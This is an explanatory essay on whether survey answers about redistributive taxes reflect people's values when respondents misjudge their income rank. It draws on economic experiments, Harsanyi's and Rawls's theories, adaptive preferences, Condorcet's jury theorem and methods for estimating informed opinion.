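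Countries differ most in how people view inequality that comes from luck. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that meritocratic views are most common in richer, more equal and more individualistic democracies. In China and India, most people opposed redistributing gains from chance. Almås and colleagues note that the United States and Norway have similar shares of meritocrats, but Americans are more often libertarians and Norwegians more often egalitarians.

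These differences cannot come from spectators favoring themselves, since none received any of the money. Yet their position in society may still have shaped their idea of fairness. In preliminary results from the 2020 slides, rich and poor spectators accepted almost exactly as much inequality as other people in their country when the three versions are combined. But Almås and colleagues also report that richer people within a country are more meritocratic. They may have learned this view at school or at work, or adopted it because it justifies their own income.

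### When participants guess their rank

When incomes were assigned at random, the Brown students behind the veil could not misjudge their rank, because they had no rank yet and had seen the full list of incomes. But they also chose taxes for cases in which their payment would depend on a general knowledge quiz, a game of Tetris or the average income of the area their family came from. In those cases they could guess where they would rank, and some guessed wrong.

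Durante and colleagues asked the students to place themselves in one of seven bands. The students were right 20% of the time, not much better than the 14% expected from random guessing. Half of the guesses were too optimistic and 30% were too pessimistic. The guesses also strongly affected the tax rates students chose. Those who expected to finish first or second chose an average of 3.3%, while those who expected to be in the bottom three chose 76.4%.

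In seven sessions, the students then learned their ranks and could choose again. For the three kinds of income they had tried to predict, the average tax rose by about 13.5 percentage points. After the researchers accounted for the difference between expected and actual rank, the remaining rise was 4.5 points and could have been due to chance. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from students discovering that they had been too optimistic about their ranks.

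This response is much stronger than those found in survey experiments on rank. One likely reason is that the students knew what every rank would earn and how each tax would change it, so learning their rank told them what they stood to gain or lose. Survey respondents can only roughly infer this from their rank. Students with a few dollars at stake may also treat the choice more like a game than they would a real tax.

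Students who knew their rank were not entirely selfish, since 31.5% of those who would have earned most with no tax still chose a positive one. But they no longer treated earned and unearned income differently. As outsiders, students had set taxes about 12 points higher on random incomes than on incomes from the quiz, whereas the researchers found no systematic difference once students knew their own rank. Someone's answer about a tax that affects her may therefore conceal a view of fairness that she holds and would act on as a spectator.

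### False beliefs that a veil leaves in place

In a laboratory experiment with a veil, people can't favor their own position, and the researchers also give them correct information about everyone's income. A survey about a real country can do only one of these things. If a pollster tells the couple how the tax would change their income, they have correct beliefs about that change but still stand to gain $600. If the pollster instead asks them to imagine that they could be any household in the country, the $600 is no longer a reason to say yes, but they may be as wrong as before about what other households earn.

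Suppose a woman in the five-household society earns 20 and values income as Harsanyi's chooser does in the earlier example. She knows her rank but thinks the richest household earns 55, when it earns 130. Behind an imagined veil, she will ask for a tax of about 30%, rather than the 44% she would ask for if she knew the true incomes. Like the misinformed follower of Rawls in the first section, she is impartial but mistaken. Hiding her rank doesn't correct her error, though the error is smaller than a selfish person's would be.

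People who judge the country by their neighbors still rely on that skewed sample behind the veil, along with their beliefs about what makes people rich. A spectator who decides about two workers knows whether one earned more through luck or productivity. To apply the same principle to a national tax, she has to guess how much each contributes to incomes in her country. Two meritocrats could make identical choices as spectators and still disagree about the tax because one thinks the rich were lucky and the other thinks they worked harder. The 2020 slides report that spectators' choices and their beliefs about the causes of inequality were uncorrelated, and that both predicted support for redistribution. Almås and colleagues add that these beliefs appear to be self-serving, so a person's own stake can still influence her choices through them.

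An imagined veil may also fail to hide a respondent's position. Hertwig, Herzog and Kozyreva (2023), in *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, note that no real decision maker can be in the situation Rawls described. They contrast this with practical ways of withholding information, such as the screens used in orchestra auditions. A screen can keep a jury from learning that a violinist is a woman, but a survey respondent who pretends not to know her income still knows it, along with her job and her street.

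The ventilator study shows that pretending not to know one's own position can be enough, at least for age. But people know how old they are and can easily imagine being young or old. It is less clear that someone who has always thought of herself as middle class can imagine the life of a household in the poorest tenth, or give it the right weight when she decides.

Researchers could test whether people can set their own position aside by showing all respondents the country's actual income distribution, telling a random half where they stand in it, and then asking everyone to choose a tax from behind an imagined veil of ignorance. If people can do this, learning their position should not change their answers.

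## Which answer expresses a person's values: the stated, the informed or the impartial one?

Someone who can set her own position aside may have three different answers to one tax question. Suppose Elena lives in the five-household society from the first section, where yearly incomes in thousands of dollars are 5, 15, 20, 30 and 130. She earns 20 and thinks the other households earn 5, 10, 15 and 30, which would put her above three of them and make the mean 16. A pollster asks her what flat tax the government should charge if it divides the proceeds equally among all households. Elena expects to lose from any such tax, so she says zero.

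If she knew the true incomes, she would see that her rank is 40% rather than 60%, and that she earns half the mean. She would ask for a tax rate of 50%, which leaves her with the most money. As a spectator setting the tax for another society with the same incomes, she would choose 36%, the lowest rate that leaves every household with at least 15.

| Income after tax, by income before tax | 5 | 15 | 20 (Elena) | 30 | 130 |
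|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax (her stated answer) | 5 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 130 |
| 36% (her impartial answer) | 15 | 21.4 | 24.6 | 31 | 95 |
| 50% (her informed answer) | 17.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 30 | 80 |

Elena's stated answer would leave her 5 worse off than the best she could do. Choosing between the informed and the impartial answer hardly affects her, but it changes the poorest household's outcome by 2.5 and the richest's by 15.

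### Taking Elena at her word

The simplest reason to go by the stated answer is respect for Elena, because the pollster asked for her opinion and she gave it. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), Harsanyi called the underlying principle preference autonomy, which holds that only a person's own wants can ultimately decide what is good or bad for her.

Anyone who replaces a person's stated answer has to guess why she gave it. Many people oppose taxes for reasons unrelated to their income rank. In Buenos Aires, correcting people who had overestimated their rank seems to have changed only a minority of their answers. Some of the others may not have believed the interviewer, but an official who changed every "no" in this group to a "yes" would probably have misreported most of those people's views.

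Officials also have aims of their own. An official who wants higher taxes will look for mistakes among people who oppose them, although supporters make mistakes too. Whoever corrects people must also choose what to tell them. In the American estate-tax experiment, the persuasive slide raised support far more than the bare facts did.

These are good reasons to count Elena's ballot as she marked it, but weaker reasons to think it shows what she values. She chose zero because she wanted more money, but zero gives her less. Someone who described her as a believer in low taxes would predict her vote correctly but misunderstand her reason for it.

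### A wish for the tax or for the money?

Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, described a similar mistake. Ron wants to recover from pneumonia and asks for medicine B only because he believes it will cure him. B does nothing against the type he has, but medicine A would work. Harsanyi concluded that Ron's informed preference is for A, because he would choose it if he knew the medical facts.

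Elena's "zero" is like Ron's request for B. She has no attachment to the rate itself. An informed preference is what a person would want if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi argued that ethics and welfare economics should be based on these preferences. In the essay that Sen and Williams published, he called them "true preferences" and added that the person must also reason carefully and be in a fit state of mind to choose.

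Other philosophers have proposed related tests. Richard Brandt asked which desires would survive if a person repeatedly and vividly confronted the relevant facts. James Griffin tied well-being to the desires people form by appreciating what the things they want are really like. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. To illustrate why such theories do not rely on actual desires, Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, described a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail.

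Mistakes can also affect what people want for its own sake. In one of Harsanyi's examples, someone chooses a concert partly for the music and partly to meet friends, and she could be wrong about either. Elena might likewise favor a low tax because she thinks it fair that people keep what they earn. If she is wrong about how much of the richest household's income comes from work, learning her own rank would not correct that mistake.

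A wish can also persist after the mistake that produced it is corrected. Harsanyi described how people come to value for its own sake something they first wanted only as a means, as when an engineering student learns mathematics for his calculations and comes to enjoy it. Suppose Elena has opposed taxes for twenty years because she wrongly thought she would lose from them. In that time she has joined a taxpayers' association, made friends there and come to dislike taxes on principle. She still answers zero after the pollster shows her the true incomes.

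Her informed preference in that case is unclear. It may be 50% if the term means what she would want had she known the incomes all along, but it is zero if it means what she wants now that she knows them. An information treatment can reveal only what she wants now. If correcting a mistake doesn't change someone's answer, the answer no longer depends on the mistake but may still have originated in it.

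### How much would Elena have to know?

Once Elena knows this year's incomes, she asks for a rate of 50%. Suppose she then learns that she can expect to earn 42 next year. As in the earlier example of households that expect to become richer, the rate that serves her best over the two years falls to 22.5%. Both answers are informed, and a third fact might change her answer again.

Theories that require full information avoid the question of where to stop, but *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that they are unworkable. One difficulty is that a person comparing possible lives needs to know what each is like from the inside, and living one changes how she experiences the next. If Elena first lived on 130 for a year, a year on 5 would feel like a loss to her, but not to someone who had always lived on 5. There may be no single perspective from which she could appreciate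 both lives as the people living them do.

Connie Rosati raised a related objection. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explained that under full-information theories, a person's good is in effect what her fully informed self, her "Ideal Advisor", would have her pursue. Rosati argued that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. But someone who absorbed that much information might become a different person, and it is not obvious why Elena should defer to her.

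Railton's version partly answers this, because it concerns what the informed Elena would want for the actual Elena, not for herself. Similarly, a wine expert can recommend a cheap bottle to a friend who would not notice the difference. But an advisor still needs standards for judging what is good for the person she advises, and *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* argues that these must be that person's own. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) distinguished four readings of Railton's formula and found problems with them.

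Rosati also objected that these theories identify a person with her current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to become. Beaulieu replied, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, that a person's ideals can be among her motives. If Elena wants to be someone who does not vote for her own financial interest, her advisor has to take that into account and might not recommend 50%.

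Most of these objections have little force against a correction as small as Elena's. She needs to learn only four other incomes, which will not make her a different person. The objections are more serious if a researcher claims to know what she would think about poverty if she understood it completely. It is safer to report what people said after learning particular facts, and to list those facts.

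### Accurate self-interest

Knowing her rank does not make Elena's answer ethical. She wanted as much money as possible both when she said zero and when she said 50%. If all five households knew the facts and cared only about their own incomes, each would be right about which tax rate served it best, but they would still disagree. From poorest to richest, they would ask for 87.5%, 62.5%, 50%, 25% and zero.

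Harsanyi treated such answers as personal preferences rather than moral ones. In the essay in Sen and Williams's collection, he distinguished personal preferences, which give extra weight to oneself, one's family and one's friends, from moral preferences, which give everyone equal weight. A millionaire who prefers capitalism because he would be a badly paid official under socialism may be reasonable, but he is expressing a personal preference. He would be making a moral judgment if he chose between the systems from behind Harsanyi's veil.

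The two kinds of preference also have different roles in his theory. Informed personal preferences show how well each person would do under each policy, and the moral judgment is an average of these results. Elena's 50% is evidence about her own welfare, to be weighed with everyone else's. She may not even want others to promote it on her behalf, since she might care more that the household with 5 gets help. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel, 1998) questions the usual assumption that taking a person into account morally means promoting her well-being.

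Harsanyi thought that impartial people who agreed on the facts, including how much each person gains or loses, would tend to reach the same moral judgment. Under the previous section's assumption about the value of income, his method gives a tax of about 44%, while Elena's impartial answer is 36%. They could agree on the facts, both be unbiased, and still differ, because she cares about a guaranteed minimum and he cares about the average. In the spectator experiments, people with nothing to gain showed the same kind of disagreement.

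Elena also needs the true incomes to apply her own standard. If incomes were what she first believed, no tax could bring the poorest household above about 8.8, so she would think 15 for everyone was impossible.

### Rawls's method of revision

Rawls proposed testing a moral answer by reflective equilibrium rather than starting from a formula such as Harsanyi's average. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts with her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is reasonably well informed, calm, and has nothing to gain or lose. She then looks for general principles that fit and explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she may revise either, and she continues until they agree.

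Elena's answer of zero is not a considered judgment, because she was misinformed and her own money was at stake. Her 50% isn't one either, because her money was still at stake. Her 36% has neither problem, but it is only a starting point. Suppose she explains it by the principle that nobody should have to live on less than 15, and then hears that the household with 5 could easily earn more but prefers not to. If she no longer wants to guarantee that household 15, she has to change the principle. If she still does, she has to give up any competing belief that people should support themselves when they can.

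Rawls favored a wide version of the method, in which a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from other fields. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his defenders mostly reject a rule that would exclude from the start every judgment based on a factual error, because they think the process itself should determine what counts as justified. For an error about rank, the timing of the correction probably matters little. But the process may lead Elena to a view she does not yet hold, so a survey can't discover it just by asking her.

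### What Elena knows from where she stands

Requiring judges to have nothing to gain or lose can exclude people who know a great deal. Elena knows what it is like to live on 20, so she may know things that a spectator cannot learn from a list of five incomes. For example, she may know that a yearly payment is useless to someone whose rent is due on Friday, or that a small raise can make a family lose its housing benefit.

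Harsanyi's own method depends on such knowledge. In the essay that Sen and Williams published, he wrote that an observer comparing people's welfare has to imagine being another person, with that person's tastes and background. An observer who hates seafood can easily underrate how much a fish lover enjoys fish, and will do better if the fish lover tells him. An impartial judge therefore needs to hear from people directly, including about what they want for themselves.

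People may also be entitled to press their own claims. If Elena says "I need this money", she isn't pretending to give a neutral verdict, and nobody has to treat her statement as one. In a vote where everyone else defends their own interests, asking only Elena to be impartial would be unfair to her. A problem arises when a pollster asks what the government should do without saying whether he wants a claim or a verdict, because Elena can honestly give either.

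But she has special knowledge of her own life, and her rank depends on other people's incomes. Respecting what she knows about living on 20 is no reason to accept her belief that three households have less.

### When people want too little

Some people know the facts and still ask for less than they might, because they have grown used to having little. In another essay in Sen and Williams's collection, the philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive and illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster distinguished adaptation, which changes how people evaluate their situation, from wishful thinking, which distorts how they see it. Correcting people's beliefs may therefore leave their adaptive preferences unchanged.

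Sen and Williams similarly argued in their introduction that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. Martha Nussbaum has argued that governments should therefore judge how people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be, rather than by how content they are.

Adaptation could make an informed answer less trustworthy than an uninformed one. In the ten-country experiment, people who learned that they were poorer than they thought became less concerned about inequality. They may have learned how bearable a low income is, but they may also have reacted to being near the bottom by deciding that the top was not worth wanting.

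Elster suggested distinguishing learning from adaptation by whether the change in preference reverses. An adapted preference tends to change back when a person's circumstances do, while what people learn usually stays with them. Researchers could follow respondents whose incomes later rose. If their concern about inequality returned although they had learned nothing new about poverty, adaptation would be the better explanation. The test is imperfect because a preference can persist for reasons other than learning. Elster noted that an addiction can also be hard to reverse.

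Elster tentatively offered a second test. Suppose Elena prefers a 50% tax to 20%, and 20% to zero, and parliament then rules out 50%. She might stop caring which of the remaining two is chosen. But if she now prefers zero to 20%, Elster would doubt that this preference is really her own, because losing one option gives her no reason to reverse her ranking of the others.

Contentment is also a poor guide to whether people are better off with their old wants. Elster imagined that the Industrial Revolution gave people in Britain more goods but raised their hopes even faster, leaving them less satisfied than before. A utilitarian who only adds up satisfaction would have to prefer the old society. Elster refused to, because he thought release from adapted wants can be worth some frustration. If Elena is unhappy to learn that she is poorer than she thought, that alone does not show that she was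 better off not knowing.

The danger of experts rewriting people's answers is greater here than with factual errors. Elena can check a list of incomes, but she cannot easily disprove a claim that poverty has shaped her wishes. Elster could list many ways in which wants fail to be autonomous, but said he had no general criterion for when they are autonomous. A poor person who opposes redistribution may simply believe what she says. If experts suspect that her wishes have adapted to poverty, they have good reason to ask her more questions and offer her real alternatives, but not to answer for her.

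### Which preferences should count?

Even a true preference may not deserve weight in a public decision. Harsanyi wanted to exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about satisfying preferences out of sympathy for people, and that sympathy cannot oblige anyone to help one person hurt another. Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, called such exclusion "laundering preferences". A constitution with individual rights lets every preference count and then forbids certain results, whereas Goodin proposed leaving some preferences out of the count. He thought a state insults its citizens merely by giving weight to other people's wish to humiliate them.

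Goodin tried to justify the screening by appealing to what people themselves want. Elena's zero misrepresents her aims because she lacked information. She may also have a preference about her preferences, such as a wish that she cared less about money. Her other goals may imply a preference she does not admit, as when a driver with long-term plans refuses to wear a seat belt. People might also agree to give up their wishes to meddle in one another's lives if everyone else does the same. Goodin's last reason is Harsanyi's point about sympathy.

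The method is hard to apply to taxes, because the same answer can come from a good or a bad motive. Suppose Elena knows all the incomes and asks for a tax rate of 60% instead of 50%. This costs her 0.2, gives the poorest household 1.3 more and takes another 11.2 from the richest. If she wants to help the poorest, Harsanyi would count her preference. If she wants to hurt the richest, he would ignore it. If she thinks such a large gap is unjust in itself, she and her opponents will disagree about whether her motive is fairness or envy.

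A broader filter might remove the wrong answer. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin worried about "external preferences", his term for preferences about what other people get. Elena's 36% is one, because as a spectator she is choosing only for others. If officials ignored all external preferences, they would discard her view of fairness along with her neighbors' malice and keep the 50% that serves her own interest. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses political and moral preferences separately from antisocial ones, and any filter for tax surveys would need to make the same distinction.

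Goodin recognized the risk of paternalism. In his account, officials may disregard a demand but may not force anyone to act against her will, and voters can remove them afterward. He also thought voters do much of the screening themselves. One vote almost never decides an election, so people lose little by voting for what they think is right. He cited evidence that Americans reward governments for a good national economy more than for improvements in their own finances.

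A survey answer usually has even less effect on the respondent's income than a vote. If Goodin is right, many stated answers are already partly impartial, which may help explain why people's answers change so little when they learn their rank. These answers could still reflect mistakes about other people's incomes.

### What a change of mind says about value

Philosophers with different views of what values are would interpret Elena's move from zero to 50% differently. A realist about justice holds that a tax is just or unjust whatever anyone thinks of it. The incomes were the same before and after Elena learned them, so the justice of the tax did not change when her answer did. Both answers were about her own gain, so a realist would treat them as weak evidence about justice. Her impartial answer of 36% is better evidence, though she could still be wrong.

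Constructivists hold that the right principles are those people would reach through a suitable procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* traces the moral point of view behind Rawls's procedure to Hume's idea of a "judicious spectator". Since Rawls's procedure hides each person's position, a preference that changes with Elena's own rank cannot affect the result. But her impartial answer has no special authority either. In this society, Rawls's rule of helping the poorest leads to a tax of 87.5%, so if his procedure is the right one, Elena's 36% is too low.

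Subjectivists hold that a person's own attitudes make things good for her. They can say that Elena's values never changed, because she wanted money throughout and only learned how to get it. But they have difficulty explaining why her informed attitudes should count for more than her actual ones. According to a passage quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, these philosophers think that informed responses constitute value rather than track something independent of them. On this view, Elena's informed attitudes can't be better in the way that a more accurate thermometer is better, because there is no independent value for them to measure.

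One answer is that an uninformed desire may not be directed at the real thing. Sobel gives the example of someone who would love the taste of pineapple but has never tried it and does not want any. He is rejecting something he has imagined. Elena likewise rejected a tax in an imagined society where the mean income was 16.

The three theories disagree more if learning her rank changes what Elena considers fair, as it did for some people in the Danish experiment. A subjectivist may have to accept that one of her values now depends on a fact about herself. A realist or a constructivist would suspect that she has found a principle to suit her interests. A pollster could check whether her view of fairness has changed by asking her, before and after she learns the incomes, which tax would be best for her and which would be fair.

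## What happens when mistaken answers are added up, and can the error be corrected?

Pollsters usually ask a thousand people or more and report the average answer or the share who say yes. If some respondents mistakenly ask for too low a tax and others for too high a tax, the mistakes might cancel out, and the poll could be right about the country even if Elena's own answer is mistaken.

### When errors cancel

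In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved the best-known result about combining answers that may be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Suppose every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, *p* is above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another. The majority is then more likely to be right the more people vote, and in a very large group it is almost certain to be right. If *p* is 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. If *p* is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right the more people vote. When *p* is 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

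Averaging many answers reduces random error but not an error that everyone shares. Suppose each of *N* people gives an answer that differs from the correct one by a shared error *b* plus a random error of typical size *s*. The average answer is then wrong by *b*, plus a random error of typical size *s*/√*N*. If *s* is 20 percentage points and *b* is 5, asking 400 people reduces the random part to 1 point, but the shared part stays at 5 points however many people answer.

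Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, used the cancelling argument to defend public opinion against the charge of ignorance. They collected 1,128 survey questions that pollsters had put to Americans more than once. On 58% of these questions, the public's answers changed by less than 6 percentage points, although many individuals know little about politics and change their answers from one survey to the next. Page and Shapiro argued that random errors and passing changes of mind offset one another. They also extended Condorcet's theorem to policy. If each person has a reasonably good chance of judging correctly whether a policy serves their own interests or the common good, a majority has a much better chance.

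Stable totals are good evidence that people are not answering at random, but weaker evidence that the totals are free of error, because a public that underestimates top incomes every year will keep giving the same mistaken answer. In *Systematic Bias Versus the Miracle of Aggregation*, Caplan makes the "miracle", in which individual errors cancel out, depend on treating ignorance as random error. That assumption often fails even for factual guesses. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that individual guesses in typical data are not centered on the truth.

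Having people make up their minds separately doesn't help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voters who never influence each other can still make the same mistake because they have seen the same evidence. In the country of twenty households described earlier, the households in the poor neighborhood with incomes of $40,000 and $50,000 see the same streets, so both wrongly conclude that they earn more than the national average, even if they never speak to each other. A theorist could restore independence by considering only people who have seen the same things. But among people who have all seen something misleading, each is more likely to be wrong than right, so Condorcet's other condition fails.

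His theorem also assumes that a correct answer exists. Each selfish voter has one, which is the tax rate that leaves that voter with the most money. There may be no correct answer when people disagree about fairness.

People with similar incomes tend to make similar mistakes about their position, so the errors from center bias are neither independent nor centered on the truth. Some of their effects can still cancel. Suppose the Dutch voted on a plan to tax the richer half and pay the poorer half, and everyone voted for what they thought would benefit them financially. In the Dutch survey, 28.9% of the poorest tenth placed themselves in the richer half and would mistakenly vote no, while 20.6% of the richest tenth placed themselves in the poorer half and would mistakenly vote yes. With 1,000 voters from each of these tenths, the 289 mistaken noes and 206 mistaken yeses would give the plan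 83 fewer votes than it would get without these mistakes, or about 4% of the 2,000 votes.

### Five people and one tax

Errors cancel less well when people are asked how high a tax should be. In an example with five people, the incomes are 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90, so the mean is 40. In the simplified tax model, a selfish person wants a rate of 1 − *y*/*m*, where *y* is her income and *m* is the mean, or zero if her income is above the mean. Each person in the example believes the mean lies halfway between their own income and 40.

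| Income | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 90 | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean income they believe in | 25 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 65 | 35 | 40 |
| Rate a selfish person wants, knowing the true mean | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 30% |
| Rate a selfish person asks for by mistake | 60% | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 22% |

The five beliefs about the mean average exactly 40, which is correct, but the tax rates these people ask for are still too low on average. The three poorer people underestimate the mean and ask for less tax than would serve them. The two richer people overestimate it, but they would want no tax even if they knew the true mean, so their errors don't offset those of the other three.

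Under majority rule, the median rate wins. The person with 30 therefore decides the outcome, and her mistake lowers the tax from 25% to about 14%. Most of the harm falls on the person with 10, who loses about 2.4, while she loses only 0.2. The person with 90 gains 6.2.

The error need not lower the tax. Most Swedes think they rank lower than they do. If they also overestimate the mean income, selfish Swedes near the middle will ask for more redistribution than would benefit them financially.

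All of this assumes that people think only of their own gain. Suppose instead that own gain carries a weight of 0.2, and that a rate all five consider fair, 30%, carries the remaining 0.8. Each person's answer is then

0.2 × (the rate that seems best for oneself) + 0.8 × 30%.

If the five know the true mean, they ask for 39, 34, 29, 24 and 24%. With the mistaken beliefs, they ask for about 36, 31, 27, 24 and 24%. The median falls only from 29% to about 27%, and the average from 30% to about 28%. The same false beliefs distort the results a fifth as much because position has a fifth of the weight.

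Even so, a small shift can change the result of a yes-or-no poll. Suppose the rate is 27%, the government proposes 30%, and everyone supports whichever rate is closer to the one they want. If people use the true mean, one of them wants 29% and says yes, so the proposal wins three to two. If they rely on their mistaken beliefs, she wants 26.9% and says no, so the proposal loses three to two.

The pooled experiments in *Learning about inequality and demand for redistribution* suggest that the weight on position is closer to 0.2 than to 1, since people who learned their true rank changed their demand for redistribution only a little on average. This inference is loose because learning one's rank does not reveal the mean. It also does not apply to mistakes about a particular tax. For example, nearly everyone who is wrong about how many Americans pay the estate tax guesses too high, and even a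 plain correction had a large effect on support for the tax.

### Telling people the facts first

A pollster can try to remove the error by giving everyone the relevant facts before asking the question, but it is hard to decide which facts are relevant. Telling people their income rank is not enough. The person with an income of 30 also needs to be told that the mean is 40 or, better, what she would pay and receive at several tax rates.

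Telling people a fact can change their answers without correcting a belief. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) surveys how economists use information treatments, and *Information Experiments* (Haaland, König and colleagues, 2024) updates its advice. One problem they discuss is priming, or drawing attention to something people already knew. A respondent who hears her income rank may start thinking about money and neighbors, and answer differently even if the figure doesn't surprise her.

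One remedy, which researchers call an active control group, is to give all respondents information but vary what they are told. For instance, half the sample could learn their rank in the country and the other half their rank in their region. Both halves would then be thinking about rank, so a difference between their answers would be more likely to come from what they had learned. The drawback is that the survey no longer records what people say without being told anything, which pollsters usually want to know too.

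Giving people a number causes a further problem when their answer is also a number. Someone who has just heard that her rank is 30% may name a tax rate near 30% because the figure is still in her head. Haaland and colleagues recommend showing some people an irrelevant number to see whether it affects their answers, and adding questions that people answer in words.

Respondents may also guess what the researcher wants to hear. A pollster who tells a woman that she is poorer than she thought and then asks about help for the poor has given her a strong hint about the expected answer. Haaland and colleagues report that this effect seems to be small in many online surveys but can matter on sensitive topics. Researchers can measure it by telling some respondents which answer they expect and seeing how much the answers change. They can also question the same people again later in what looks like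 an unrelated survey, with a different layout and consent form. If people who were told their true position still answer differently from those who weren't, a wish to please is an unlikely explanation.

In Germany, a survey a year later showed that most of the correction had faded. Whether this matters depends on what the poll is for. A pollster predicting next year's election should expect voters to have forgotten their rank by then. A pollster who wants to know what people would choose if they knew the facts can use the answers they gave while they still remembered their rank.

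The correction may also work least well on the people with the largest errors. Haaland and colleagues note that people may distrust information that is too far from what they already believe. A man who puts himself at the 60th percentile may accept that he is at the 50th but dismiss a claim that he is at the 10th. The poll would then correct small errors but not large ones. Asking people again afterward where they think they rank would reveal this, though some may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

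### Estimating what informed people would say

Political scientists have also tried to estimate informed opinion without giving people new information. They compare people who are alike in traits such as income, education and age but differ in how much they know about politics, then predict what everyone would say if they knew as much as the best informed.

In its simplest form, the method fits an equation to survey answers:

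*S* = *a* + *bk* + *cx* + *dkx*.

Here *S* is the probability that a person supports a policy, and *k* is her score on a political knowledge quiz, from 0 to 1. A personal characteristic is represented by *x*, which might be 1 if she is poor and 0 if she is rich. The difference that knowledge makes is *b* among the rich and *b* + *d* among the poor. Real studies include many characteristics, each with its own *c* and *d*, and use a version of the equation that keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1. After estimating the numbers, the researcher sets *k* to 1 for everyone, leaves each person's characteristics unchanged, and averages the predicted probabilities.

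Suppose half the population is rich and half is poor, and the estimates are *a* = 50, *b* = −20, *c* = 0 and *d* = 40, in percentage points. The rich average 0.75 on the quiz and the poor 0.25, so 35% of the rich and 55% of the poor support the policy. A poll finds 45% support. With full knowledge, 30% of the rich and 70% of the poor would support it, or 50% overall. The raw poll understates informed support because the rich are closer to their informed view than the poor are to theirs.

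Althaus (1998), in *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, used American election surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that polls often misrepresented the mix of views in society because political knowledge was low and unevenly spread across social groups. Another paper by Althaus, *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality*, describes how this happens. People who know little about politics are more likely to say they have no opinion, and when they do answer, they answer more randomly. Well-informed people tend to be affluent, so polls can make a country look more conservative on economic questions than it is.

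Larry Bartels applied the method to the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. *Uninformed votes* (1996) estimates that individual votes differed from what fully informed voters would have chosen by about 10 percentage points on average. *The Irrational Electorate* puts the average difference in election results at 3 points. Most of the individual error therefore cancelled out, but the rest was enough to decide a close election. The remaining error favored incumbents, who did almost 5 points better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats, who did almost 2 points better.

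The method's main weakness, which also complicated the dispute over the Bush tax cuts, is that people who follow politics closely may differ from others in more than knowledge. They may be more stubborn or more partisan, and would remain so even if everyone else knew as much as they do. The equation treats all these differences as effects of knowledge.

High scorers on a political quiz can also be wrong about the facts. In a 1988 survey that Bartels cites, most strong Democrats said inflation had risen under President Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. He adds that such partisan mistakes are often most common among people who know a lot about politics in general. Setting *k* to 1 might therefore make the predicted public more partisan without making it better informed.

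In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, Gilens (2001) used ordinary surveys and randomized experiments to test how knowing particular facts, such as whether crime was rising or how much of the federal budget went to foreign aid, affects people's political views. Ignorance of these facts led many Americans to hold views they would not otherwise have held, and general knowledge scores did not fully capture this effect. One's own income rank is a fact of this kind, since someone who can name every member of the cabinet may still not know how many households are poorer than theirs.

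A researcher could correct a stated answer *S* for rank error directly, using *S* − *b*(*r* − *q*), where *r* is perceived rank, *q* is true rank, and *b* is the change in support associated with each point of perceived rank. This correction can shift answers in the wrong direction, even though it looks more precise than a knowledge score. In the five countries Hoy described, it would predict that poor people who had overrated themselves would worry more about inequality once they learned their true rank, but they worried less.

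An estimate of *b* should therefore come from an experiment. It is even better to give the facts to a random half of a survey's sample. The average answer in that half is an estimate of informed opinion, so no equation is needed. This method has all the weaknesses of telling people the facts, but it does not depend on comparing people who may differ in other ways.

### Asking about every position

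Correcting a selfish person's beliefs makes her answer reflect her self-interest more accurately. To learn about her principles as well, a researcher can show her the true incomes and ask which tax rate she would want at each of them. Suppose the person who earns 30 gives her own gain a weight of 0.2. At incomes of 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90, she would choose rates of 39, 34, 29, 24 and 24%. A purely selfish person would choose 75, 50, 25, 0 and 0%, and someone who cared only about fairness would choose the same rate at every income.

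The researcher can recover both parts of her view from her answers, without knowing what she earns or where she thinks she stands. Her answers fall by 15 points from the lowest income to the highest, compared with 75 for a selfish person, so the weight she puts on her own gain is 15/75, or 0.2. At an income of 50 or more, no tax is in her interest, so her 24% must be 0.8 times the rate she considers fair, which is therefore 30%.

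The arithmetic works only if she combines the two motives in this simple way and has seen the true incomes. If she had to imagine the incomes and thought the mean was 35, she would base all five answers on the same mistake.

As with an imagined veil, people may also struggle to picture lives they have never lived. A respondent who gets the same question five times will notice that the researcher is checking whether her principles depend on her income, and she may repeat one number to look principled. Asking each person about a single, randomly chosen income would avoid this. It would show how much position matters in the sample as a whole, but not for any one person.

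### The same question as participant and spectator

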